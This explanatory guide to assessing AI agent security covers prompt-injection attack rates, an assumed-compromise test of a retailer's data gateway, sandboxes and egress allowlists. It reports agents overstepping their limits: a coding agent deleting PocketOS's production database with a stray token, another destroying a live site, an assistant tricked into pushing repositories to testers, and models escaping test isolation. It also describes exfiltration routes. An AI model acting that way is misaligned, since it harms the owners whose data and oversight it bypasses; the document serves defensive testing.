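An agent can work through typed commands and tools, or it can use a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it used a graphical interface. After 15 tries, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of cases there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it only called tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 has the same weakness.

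Shade gives the opposite ranking. Two of its 2,800 attempts through a graphical interface succeeded, a rate of 0.07%, compared with 9.26% in coding. The substitute model probably explains part of the difference, since it answered only 10% of the requests in the graphical test. Because Gray Swan's two kinds of test differ on which interface is weakest, an assessor shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

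The 0.0% tool-use figure seems the closest match for the retailer's agent, which reads emails and calls tools, but it comes from fixed attacks. Anthropic reports results from more demanding tests for coding, graphical interfaces and browsers. It reports none for an agent that only calls tools, so the retailer will have to run those tests itself.

The attack success rate also depends on the model's settings. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of its attempts against Sonnet 5 with thinking on and 40.30% with it off. A retailer that turns thinking off to save money is running a different system from the one in the main table. For earlier cards, Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking, because a default setting had changed.

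Small differences in attack success rates are often due to chance. With thinking off, the first attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.15% of tries without probes and 0.20% with them. Those rates are about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 tries each, a difference that chance could easily produce, so they aren't good evidence that the probes helped the attacker.

### From one try to a campaign

Attackers rarely stop after one email. A campaign is one attacker's series of tries against one deployment, and the assessor needs the chance that at least one of them succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

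$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Shade's coding results show how badly that assumption can fail. At a 9.26% success rate per attempt, a scenario would have about a four-in-a-billion chance of resisting 200 independent attempts. Attacks should therefore have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but nine resisted every attempt.

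The likely reason is that 9.26% is an average over scenarios that differ greatly. Suppose an organisation runs two agents, and attacks succeed against one of them 10% of the time and never against the other. The average is 5%, for which the formula gives a 92% chance that a campaign of 50 tries succeeds. But the campaign would almost always succeed against the first agent and never against the second, so its chance against an agent picked at random is about 50%. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, the true chance is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

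The formula still isn't a safe upper limit for a particular deployment, which may be weaker than average. In the graphical-interface test, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in five of 2,800 tries, or 0.18%. All five successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was 5 in 200, or 2.5%. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 9% at the average rate and 72% at that scenario's rate. The other 13 scenarios may also be vulnerable, since a scenario with a true rate of 0.1% would show no successes in 200 tries about four times in five.

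The formula's error usually grows with the number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for that model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The first prediction is close and the second is far too high, as one would expect if attacks succeed quickly against some set-ups and hardly ever against others.

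The formula can also understate the risk when attackers learn. If the fortieth email is better than the first because the attacker has seen 39 replies, a success rate measured on early attempts understates the campaign's chance of success. Detection lowers that chance, since a blocked sender can't finish. The formula is still a reasonable starting point for one deployment and one kind of attacker, provided the assessor checks how the successes are distributed.

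### When no attack succeeds

Anthropic repeated the browser test with what it calls auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Across 110 scenarios with ten tries each, none of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but this does not show that the risk is zero.

To see what the result allows, ask how high the true rate could be before 1,100 straight failures became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%. The limit is the value of *p* for which

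$$(1-p)^{1100} = 0.05,$$

which is about 0.27%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A rate of 0.27% sounds negligible, but over a campaign of 50 independent tries it gives about a 13% chance of success.

Even that limit assumes that the ten tries within a scenario were independent. If one failure in a scenario nearly guaranteed the other nine, the test provides only 110 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit becomes 3/110, or about 2.7%. This second limit applies to scenarios, so an attacker with ten tries could still succeed in up to 2.7% of scenarios like these. The actual dependence between tries is probably somewhere between these two cases, so a careful report gives both limits.

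Neither limit applies to a stronger attacker. The testers wrote the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them, so nobody had tailored them to get past auto mode. Against the older Fable 5, under the same protection, one of 1,100 attempts succeeded, after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Anthropic says it checked every successful browser attack by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

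### The retailer's test

The retailer's assessor sets up a copy of the support agent with the same model version, prompt, tools, filters and settings, and fills its database with invented customers. Before the test begins, the assessor defines success as the agent asking the gateway for the records of any customer other than the one whose email it is handling. A request counts even if the gateway refuses it, because this test measures the model, and the gateway should be tested separately.

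The testers act as adaptive attackers. They send an email with hidden instructions, read the agent's reply and log, and use what they learn to revise the next email. They agree in advance to make 600 tries and record every one. If a team stopped at its first success, for example on the fourth email, it would report a 25% success rate from almost no evidence. Recording only the most promising emails would also produce a meaningless rate.

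Three of the 600 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.5%. With so few successes, another 600 attempts might easily have produced one or six, so the rate is usually reported with a 95% range, which here runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of three or fewer successes at the upper end.

The assessor puts those rates into the formula for campaigns of different lengths:

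| Tries in the campaign | At 0.5% per try | Range, from 0.1% to 1.5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% to 14% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% to 53% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% to 95% |

The assessor sets the standard campaign at 50 tries, judging that a patient outsider could easily send that many emails in a few days. A campaign of that size turns the model at least once about 22% of the time, with a range of 5% to 53%. A finding should give the number of tries next to the percentage, since the same agent has only a 0.5% chance of being turned on a single try. The 22% is the chance that the agent asks for the wrong records, not the chance that anyone's data leaves the company. Some assessors would give the model no credit for the 78% of campaigns in which it is never turned.

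All 600 tries targeted one set-up, so the 0.5% figure doesn't average over unlike scenarios, but the tries may still resemble each other. If the three successful emails were small variations on one idea, an attacker who finds that idea will do much better than 0.5%, while one who doesn't may never succeed. If all three successes came in the last 100 tries, that would suggest the testers were learning. An attacker who started with their knowledge might then succeed on 3% of tries, which gives a 78% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. The assessor therefore keeps the successful emails, records when each one came in the sequence, and resends each several times to see whether it works reliably.

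The 95% range accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't allow for more skilled attackers, and skill can matter far more than sampling error, as the sixfold rise in Fable 5.1's rate between the two versions of Shade shows. The range applies to this version of the model against attackers with about the same skill and time as the retailer's testers.

More tries would narrow the range. To show that a 50-try campaign succeeds less than about 5% of the time, the testers would need to show that each try succeeds less than roughly 0.1% of the time. By the rule of three, that requires around 3,000 tries without a success. The retailer may decide to spend the money on the gateway instead.

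If the retailer adds a filter that catches the three successful emails, sending the same 600 again will probably produce no successes. The rule of three would then put the rate below 0.5%, but only for those emails, which the testers wrote to beat an agent without the filter. To measure the new system, the testers have to attack it again with emails adapted to the filter.

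## Checking least privilege with the model assumed compromised

The retailer's testers estimate that a campaign of 50 hostile emails has about a 22% chance of getting the support agent to ask for another customer's records. The gateway determines whether the agent then receives them, and an assessor can check the gateway without sending more hostile emails. In an assumed-compromise test, the tester uses the agent's identity to make the tool calls a hijacked agent might make and records which ones the controls allow.

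*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) makes the same assumption in a security design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The paper's wording is "We grant the attacker the agent", meaning that once an injection succeeds, the attacker chooses every later tool call and every value in it. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't prove that the design's controls work. Testers can still use the assumption to assess how much protection the other controls provide when the model provides none.

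### Why the model stays out of the test

At a success rate of 0.5% per email, a tester working through the model would need about 200 emails for each attempt to get past the gateway, and about 4,000 to try 20 different ways. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a hijacked model can get a call wrong, and the tester then couldn't tell whether the gateway would have refused a correct one.

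Keeping the tests separate also stops the assessor from counting the model's refusals twice. Those refusals already account for the 78% of campaigns in which the model never requests the wrong records. If the tester also scored them as blocks by the gateway, the gateway would look more effective than it is.

The two results also go out of date for different reasons. A new model version makes the 22% obsolete but does not change the gateway. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) makes this point about a proxy that hides forbidden tools from a model and refuses calls to them. Models may attempt unauthorised calls at different rates, but the proxy blocks the calls whichever model is connected.

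An assumed-compromise test tends to overstate what a real hijacking achieves, because few attackers can steer a model as precisely as a tester who types the tool calls by hand. The result shows what could happen once the model is compromised, and assessors need other evidence to estimate how often that occurs.

### What the tester writes down

Before each call, the tester writes down what the control should do. NIST's glossary entry *Test* defines testing as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. Without a written expectation, the tester may be tempted to decide afterwards that the result was fine. The tester then records what the call attempted, which component, if any, blocked it, and what was completed.

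An error message doesn't prove that a control blocked an action. The refund function might time out and return an error after the payment system has already paid. OpenAI recommends keeping evidence of both what an agent attempted and what occurred. To find out what occurred, the tester has to check the records of the payment system and the database.

A call can also fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a mistyped customer number. The tester therefore pairs every forbidden call with a permitted one that uses the same function on the customer whose case is open. If the permitted call also fails, the forbidden call's failure does not show that the gateway blocked it. The pairing also detects a gateway that blocks every call, including those the system needs.

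NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53A) warns that assessment procedures can disturb live systems or even take a component offline. The retailer's tester therefore works on the copy of the agent that the team built for the injection tests, with the live gateway's settings loaded into it. Because the copy may have drifted from the live system, the tester then repeats a few calls there, using two fictional customers added for this purpose.

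### Four grades of evidence

In most assessments, the assessor can't attack every control and so needs a way to show how well the evidence supports each one. A four-grade scale is enough.

| Evidence grade | What the assessor knows | Nearest method in SP 800-53A |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | A document or a member of staff describes the control | Examine (documents) or interview |
| Configured | The assessor has seen the control switched on in the live settings | Examine (the mechanism itself) |
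| Tested | The control did its job in an ordinary test | Test |
| Attacked | The control held against a tester who was pursuing a goal and changing approach after each failure | Test, in greater depth |

SP 800-53A names three assessment methods (examine, interview and test) but doesn't rank them, so the grades are not NIST's. It rates the effort put into each method as basic, focused or comprehensive, separately for depth (how rigorous the work was) and coverage (how much of the control the assessor looked at). These details come from an edition that NIST (2022) replaced with Revision 5. NIST's *assessment method* lists the same three methods for the new edition.

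The distinction between claimed and configured controls follows one in NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which separates looking directly at a mechanism from reading what someone else has written about it. An engineer at the retailer may sincerely believe that the gateway filters customer records. An assessor who opens the settings and finds the filter switched on has slightly better evidence, but still hasn't seen the filter block anything.

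A grade describes the evidence for a control, so a control that an assessor has only seen configured may still be excellent. Each grade also needs a date and a note of what it covers, since a filter can stop a skilled attacker on one function and be missing from another. If a control fails when attacked, the assessor keeps its earlier grade and records the failure beside it.

NIST encourages assessors to reuse earlier product tests as far as they apply. But a vendor's test report on the gateway product covers the vendor's settings, and the retailer uses its own, so the assessor would file the report under "claimed" for the retailer's record limit.

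Organisations don't have to bring every control up to the top grade, because NIST lets them match their effort to the assurance they need. At the retailer, the gateway's record limit is the obvious control to concentrate on because it protects 400,000 customers' records.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The NIST least-privilege control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, already covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to agents without any new rule. The difficulty is deciding which user an agent is acting for, and whether it should have that user's permissions or its own.

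Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone without access tricks into using its authority for them. The program has no fault in the usual sense. Quarkslab, a security company, gives the example of a medical assistant that summarises records for patients over a web page and starts leaking other patients' records. Quarkslab traces the leak to tools that accept any request from the model, and warns against blaming the assistant's prompt. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call agents "confused deputies by construction", because they act on language that an attacker may have written.

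Many agents run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, database permissions usually belong to such accounts, and identity checks verify who is calling but not what the agent is about to do. If the retailer's agent requests another customer's order history, the request still comes from an authorized account, so it passes the identity check.

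An agent can instead use the login of the person it works for. It then has all of that person's permissions and no others. An assistant that summarises a finance director's email could also approve payments.

The tighter arrangement allows only what the agent and the user may both do. If *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *U* the set open to the user, then

$$\text{allowed actions} = A \cap U.$$

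Podala Narasimha describes how to build this. The gateway exchanges the user's token, a digital pass that proves a login, for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. Each tool then checks the request against both sets of permissions. For example, the retailer's agent may be allowed to read any customer's orders and pay refunds, while a customer may read their own orders and change their own address. When the agent acts for a customer, it can then only read that customer's orders.

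A strict overlap of permissions works for records but not for refunds. Customers can't issue themselves refunds, so the overlap would stop the agent from doing half its job. The retailer has to give the agent its own refund authority and limit it another way, here with the $100 cap.

Customers who email the retailer haven't logged in, so there is no token to exchange. Some component has to decide which customer each email belongs to, and the overlap is only as good as that decision. Iyer and Babu require the facts that unlock a risky action to come from a trusted source, such as verified metadata or a step the user confirmed, and never from free text an outsider could have written. In their benchmark, this defence kept injected instructions away from high-risk tools, but it collapsed when they let an injection forge the unlocking fact. A customer number typed in the body of an email can be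 forged in the same way, so the tester needs to check whether the gateway ever relies on one.

### Filters, credentials and combinations

If the database returns 50 customers' orders and the prompt tells the model to use only one customer's, a hijacked model can still repeat the other 49, so the orders have to be filtered before they reach the model. In a test case from AppSec Labs, testers establish whether the access check is in the prompt, in the software that routes the model's calls, or in the service that carries them out. *Prompts Don't Protect* gave three models explicit lists of the tools they were authorised to use and found that the models did not reliably keep to them.

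A check in the service itself is the hardest to get around. In Podala Narasimha's design, the Kubernetes server applies its own rules to the agent's account, so they still hold if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. By contrast, the retailer's database accepts connections only from the gateway, which is useful, but it returns any record the gateway requests.

Some designs hide a risky tool until the task needs it. Iyer and Babu point out that an agent asked to summarise an email does not need tools that send, forward or delete, and that if those tools stay visible, the only defence is the model's willingness to refuse. Hiding a tool works only if the platform also rejects calls to it while it is hidden, which they state as an assumption. The tester checks this by calling the hidden tool by name.

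OpenAI advises against long-lived and shared credentials and prefers short-lived ones tied to a task and a particular system. It also warns that a token the agent has already obtained may still work after the task ends. To check this, the tester can copy a token during one case, close the case, and try the token again. The search for credentials should cover any password or token in a file the agent can open, as well as the agent's official credentials.

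Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as in Willison's trifecta. Iyer and Babu grade each tool's risk separately and acknowledge that this misses risks that arise only when tools are used in sequence. The retailer's gateway accepts nine functions, which makes 36 pairs, not counting longer chains. The tester starts with pairs in which one function changes what another will allow.

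### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, vehicles and customers. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it hit a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and searched for a token that would let it. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also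 delete volumes. A single call deleted the production data in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the token and the call, and adds that Railway later recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reported. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to a workspace or to a single project and environment. He concedes that PocketOS's token covered the whole account and that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Most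 of the narrower kinds limit where a token works more than what it can do, so a token for the production project could probably still have deleted that project's data.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane cited Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab answers that Railway keeps separate disaster copies off site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane was writing some 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, so in practice his business had no backup newer than January.

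The agent's instructions included written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked why it had acted, it quoted these rules and said it had broken each one. Crane treats this answer as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation describes what happened inside it. Crane also concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," and the deletion is much stronger evidence for that.

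There was no attacker, so testing the model with hostile emails would have missed the danger. An assumed-compromise test would probably have found it, because a tester with the agent's access would have searched the files the agent could open, found the token, and tried it on a volume created for the test.

Railway has since changed its interface so that deletions by API call can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions in its dashboard can. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An assessor should grade that as claimed until someone has tested it, because a fixed set of tools can still include one that does damage.

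### Twenty routes at the retailer

The tester's only goal at the retailer is to reach the records of any customer other than the one whose case is open. The tester starts with an ordinary test, in which the gateway returns the right customer's orders and refuses a plain request for someone else's. The status of the record limit therefore changes from "configured" to "tested". The tester then spends two days trying to get around the limit.

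| Route | Tried | Reached other customers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Change the customer or order number in an ordinary lookup | 6 | 0 |
| Use a search or listing function | 4 | 1 |
| Change which customer the case belongs to | 3 | 1 |
| Reuse a token from another case, or an expired one | 3 | 0 |
| Connect to the database without the gateway | 2 | 0 |
| Look for other credentials in files the agent can open | 2 | 0 |
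| **Total** | **20** | **2** |

One working route is a search by postcode, which returns the name, address and recent orders of everyone who matches. The gateway filters each function by its own rule, and nobody had written one for this search.

The other uses a function that links an email to a customer account. The retailer added it because customers often write from an address the retailer has no record of. The agent reads the customer number in the email and passes it to the function, and from then on the gateway treats that customer's records as part of the open case. The link function and the order lookup each work as intended, but together they make the gateway a confused deputy, because text written by an outsider determines whose records it releases.

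The tester stops after reading the records of 30 invented customers through each route. Nothing has slowed or blocked the calls, so the test gives no reason to think anything would stop a hijacked agent from copying the whole database.

Reporting that the gateway is 90% effective would be wrong, because the failure rate depends on which routes the tester chose to try. The tester could have added 20 more variations on the customer number, all of which the gateway would have blocked, and the failure rate would have fallen from 10% to 5% without making any customer safer. For the same reason, if the gateway had blocked all 20 original routes, the assessor could not have used the rule of three from the injection tests to put the true failure rate below about 15%. That rule requires tries that resemble a random sample of what attackers would do, and the tester did not choose the routes that way.

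The 10% is the chance that a hijacked agent finds a working route if it tries only one, chosen at random. If it tries five different routes, the chance of finding one that works rises to 45%, and with ten it is 76%. Even these figures may understate the retailer's risk, because the agent, unlike an outsider, can see the gateway's functions, and the hidden instructions need only tell it to use whatever search it has.

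The assessor leaves the record limit's grade at "tested" and lists both failures next to it. The tokens and the database connection reach "attacked", but only for the routes tried. The tester also reads the agent's saved notes, which aren't on the list of routes because the agent is supposed to reuse them between cases. The notes contain no names or addresses.

### Harm inside the permissions

Even if the retailer closes both routes and the gateway never releases the wrong record again, the agent can still refund a parcel that arrived intact. Least privilege doesn't prevent this because the agent needs the refund tool for its task.

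Iyer and Babu acknowledge this limit in their own defence, which doesn't prevent the misuse of a tool after proper authorisation or bad values in a permitted call. Fortune (2026) reports a case of the same limit with no attacker involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was updating a website for the engineer Alexey Grigorev when it destroyed the site's live network, services and database, including years of course data. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop had led the agent to treat the live system as duplicates it could delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and later wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent by letting it make and carry out the changes from end to end. Deleting infrastructure was part of the job, so an account with narrower permissions might not have prevented the loss.

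Rules about the content of a request can prevent some of this harm. Podala Narasimha notes that ordinary Kubernetes permissions can allow or forbid an agent to change how many copies of a program run, but can't allow the change while ruling out zero copies. That takes a second kind of rule, which inspects each request. The retailer's $100 limit works the same way, so the payment system refuses when the tester asks for a $101 refund. But it pays $100 on an order with no complaint against it, because no rule covers whether the retailer owes the money.

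The assessor reports the refund and disclosure scenarios separately because fixing the gateway would greatly reduce the disclosure risk but would not change the refund risk.

### How the check goes wrong

A model's answers about its own access are unreliable. When the tester asks the retailer's agent whether it can see other customers' orders, it replies, following its prompt, that it can see only the current customer's, but the postcode search shows otherwise. A model may also offer to do things it has no tool for, and a tester who believes it will report a hole that doesn't exist. The Cloud Security Alliance makes a related point about PyRIT, a tool that automates hostile conversations with a model and scores the replies. PyRIT can measure how often a model refuses a malicious request, but the alliance warns that the real risk often lies in the gap between what the agent says and what it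 can do.

Reading the policy is better, but it can still mislead. Railway's documentation described a 48-hour recovery window for deleted volumes. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked to recover a volume lost on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that the window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, and that the API documentation described API deletions as permanent. Both documents were accurate, but anyone who had read only the first would have expected to be able to recover a volume deleted through the API.

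The assessor is concerned with the agent's effective permission, which is everything its identity can do, including through inherited roles, stray credentials and other services. At PocketOS, a permission intended for managing domains effectively allowed the agent to delete the company's data. Under the retailer's policy, the agent "may access only the records needed for the current case", which is a good statement of what to test.

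Finally, the permissions may change after the test. OpenAI warns that a connector, the software that links an agent to another service, may be read-only today and gain a write action in an update. It advises keeping new actions blocked until the responsible person has reviewed them. The retailer's design document lists eight functions, but its gateway accepts nine. The supplier of the order system added the ninth, the postcode search, in a routine update three weeks after the retailer had approved the connector, and the gateway passes on new functions by default.

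An assessor working from the design document would have tested eight functions and missed the system's worst vulnerability. The tester instead gets the current list of functions from the gateway on the first morning and saves a copy with the results. The copy includes each function's description and inputs, since an update can change what a function does without changing its name. The retailer can compare the copy with the live list every night. If they differ, the 2-in-20 result no longer applies to the gateway, and the tester has to test it again.

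## Checking sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic

If a hijacked support agent opens other customers' records, the data must still leave the retailer's systems before an outsider can read it. The sandbox and the egress allowlist should keep the data from leaving. Assessors often cover both with a phrase like "the agent is sandboxed", which gives the reader little information, because an agent in an excellent sandbox can still copy a database to the internet if outbound connections are open.

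### Four strengths of isolation

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Sandboxes run on a host machine and differ mainly in how much of its kernel the agent's programs can reach.

The lightest kind of sandbox, such as macOS Seatbelt, is a set of rules on a running program. The kernel refuses whatever the rules forbid, such as writing outside one folder. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains why the operating system should enforce these rules rather than the agent's own software. That software can check the command the agent requests, but not the other programs the command then starts.

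A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but it still uses the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough for an escape, as Podala Narasimha points out. Careless settings can also allow an escape, such as giving the container special privileges or access to the host's folders.

Some containers get their own user-space kernel, which runs as an ordinary program. gVisor is the usual example. It handles the container's system calls itself, which exposes less of the host's kernel but slows programs that make many system calls. NVIDIA prefers this to a plain container but warns that its guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

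A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own full kernel. Kata Containers, for instance, runs each group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. An attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to escape needs another flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs it. NVIDIA recommends this level of isolation for coding agents and finds that the overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model.

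| Isolation | What it still depends on |
|---|---|
| Rules on a process | The host's kernel, and rules that cover every file and connection that matters |
| Container | The host's kernel, and settings that grant no extra privileges |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The user-space kernel, and the smaller part of the host's kernel beneath it |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the physical hardware |

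The order describes only how hard it is to break out to the host. An ordinary container like the retailer's would be a weak choice for a coding agent, which runs code that an attacker may have influenced. The retailer's support agent has no tool for running code, so an attacker would need a flaw in the harness, perhaps in the part that opens attachments, before a kernel flaw became useful.

The sandbox may also cover less of the agent than its owners think. According to NVIDIA, many agent products isolate only the commands that the agent runs, while start-up scripts, local connectors and file-editing tools run outside the sandbox. If the agent can edit the configuration of one of those programs, it may be able to run commands on the host without escaping the sandbox. NVIDIA therefore recommends that the operating system block changes to these configuration files, even inside the agent's own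 folder. The assessor lists every program in the harness and checks where each one runs.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

Any program in a sandbox can usually read the passwords and keys stored there, so a hijacked agent that finds a key doesn't need to escape the sandbox to misuse it. NVIDIA notes that sandboxes often inherit unneeded keys from the developer's computer. It recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and having a separate service supply short-lived ones for the task.

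Podala Narasimha's design goes further by giving the agent no network route to the Kubernetes server it manages. The agent sends each request to a gateway, and the tools behind the gateway hold the credentials. The retailer's gateway works in much the same way. When the agent asks for an order, the gateway checks the request, adds the database password, and returns only the result. An attacker who hijacks the agent can make requests while the hijacking lasts, but can't steal the password and use it later.

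The program that holds the key then becomes a target. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the March edition of a report by Google's security consultancy, describes how testers exploited a flaw in a tool that a chatbot used for an outside task. They recovered the key that the chatbot used to query sensitive service tickets. An assessor who finds no keys in the sandbox should therefore also test the tools and the gateway.

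### How an egress allowlist works

When the agent's software opens a connection, a program outside the sandbox compares the destination with the allowlist and either passes the traffic or refuses it. That program has to be outside because a hijacked agent could otherwise change the list.

The retailer's list has four entries: the model provider, the payment company, the supplier of the support software, and a parcel carrier whose website the agent checks for deliveries. Each entry is a name, such as a company's web address, because the numeric addresses behind names change. For this reason, Podala Narasimha considers rules based only on numeric addresses insufficient.

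Most web traffic is encrypted, so a filter that checks only site names can identify the site an agent contacts but not the page or account it uses there. A filter that decrypts the traffic can apply finer rules, but it requires more work and adds another system that handles sensitive data.

Before connecting to a site, the computer has to look up the site's numeric address, and that lookup can reach a name server run by an attacker. If the agent puts a customer's details into the name it looks up, the data can leave even when the filter blocks the connection that follows. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to trusted servers. Those servers should also refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, because otherwise they may forward the lookup to the attacker's server.

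Some organisations also scan outgoing data for sensitive content, often by its classification label. Jurgen Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, told Infosecurity Magazine that he has seen AI systems in which an attacker could change the labels to get past the scanner (*AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*). Relabelling has no effect on an allowlist, which doesn't need to recognise the data.

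### Approved sites that attackers also use

The new edition of the report, Mandiant (2026), published in September, draws on tests of working AI systems. One test involved a company's internal assistant for managing code repositories. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes how the testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, which was an approved domain. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account.

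An allowlist restricts traffic by site, so if an allowed site lets anyone open an account, attackers can use it too. This qualifies Clinton's view that an allowlist is the strongest control against prompt injection. Keeping the company's credentials out of the sandbox wouldn't have helped either, because the testers used their own. The outgoing filter would have needed to reject any token the company hadn't issued, or to allow uploads only to the company's own account.

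The account shows that the route was open, but it doesn't include the model's name or the number of attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack works. The testers also seem to have dealt with the assistant directly, which is easier than getting an email past a support agent.

The model provider is the one destination that almost every agent must reach. Podala Narasimha treats it as outside the organisation's trust boundary, even though the agent's network rules must permit traffic to it. An attacker with an account at the same provider could tell the agent to send files to that account. The gateway can prevent this by replacing the key on every request with the retailer's own.

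The other issue arises even without an attack. Each time the agent reads an order, the order's contents go to the provider as part of the prompt. The retailer accepted this when it chose the provider, so the assessor doesn't count it as a leak. The report should still state which data the contract lets the provider keep and for how long, since a breach at the provider could expose that data.

### How much a sandbox adds

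Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured the effect of adding a sandbox to other controls. Jing built a policy gate, a program that checks each action against written rules before it runs, and tested it with 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous commands, and 63 cases that involve tampering with approvals or deliberately breaking a component. The attacker already controls the agent, as in an assumed-compromise test.

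Five of the disguised commands couldn't run on any system, so the attack success rates are shares of the other 117.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Policy gate | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Policy gate and sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the gate let through. By comparison, Jing told three models to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous, but 90% to 100% of a sample of the disguised commands still got through.

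When the gate asked for a person's approval, Jing assumed that the agent approved its own request. This assumption makes the gate look worse at stopping attacks than it would with a careful human reviewer, and it probably makes the gate's record of refusing no legitimate tasks look better.

All six refusals came from the sandbox. Jing attributes them to the gate allowing work in a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't let the agent change. An organisation could fix this by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries. If it doesn't, staff who lose one task in nine may well ask for a looser sandbox.

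The 7.7% comes from rules that predict what the sandbox would do, and they don't predict it very well. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Five of the 66 that gave a usable result succeeded (7.6%). That doesn't confirm the 7.7%, which covers a different set of attacks. The rules had predicted that 3.0% of those 66 would succeed, but none of the predicted attacks was among the five that did.

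Of those five, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, which the sandbox permits, and leftover files from the test made a fourth unclear. Only one crossed the boundary. The sandbox blocked writing files outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deleting files outside it only on the drive that held the workspace. An assessor who had tested writing and assumed that deletion worked the same way would have missed this.

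Jing's best evidence for the sandbox is a comparison of 88 attacks, each run with the sandbox on and off. Forty-five attacks were blocked only with the sandbox on, and none were blocked only with it off. But one author wrote both the attacks and the defences and ran everything on a single Windows computer. Most of the attacks try to change or delete things on that computer, while the retailer is worried about data leaving. For these reasons, the retailer's assessor can't reuse the 7.7% figure.

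Jing's experience supports testing over reading designs. The tests exposed four defects in the gate and its supporting software that design reviews had missed. One defect made the gate refuse some requests it should have considered, which in the totals only made the system look stricter.

### Test environments that weren't cut off

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

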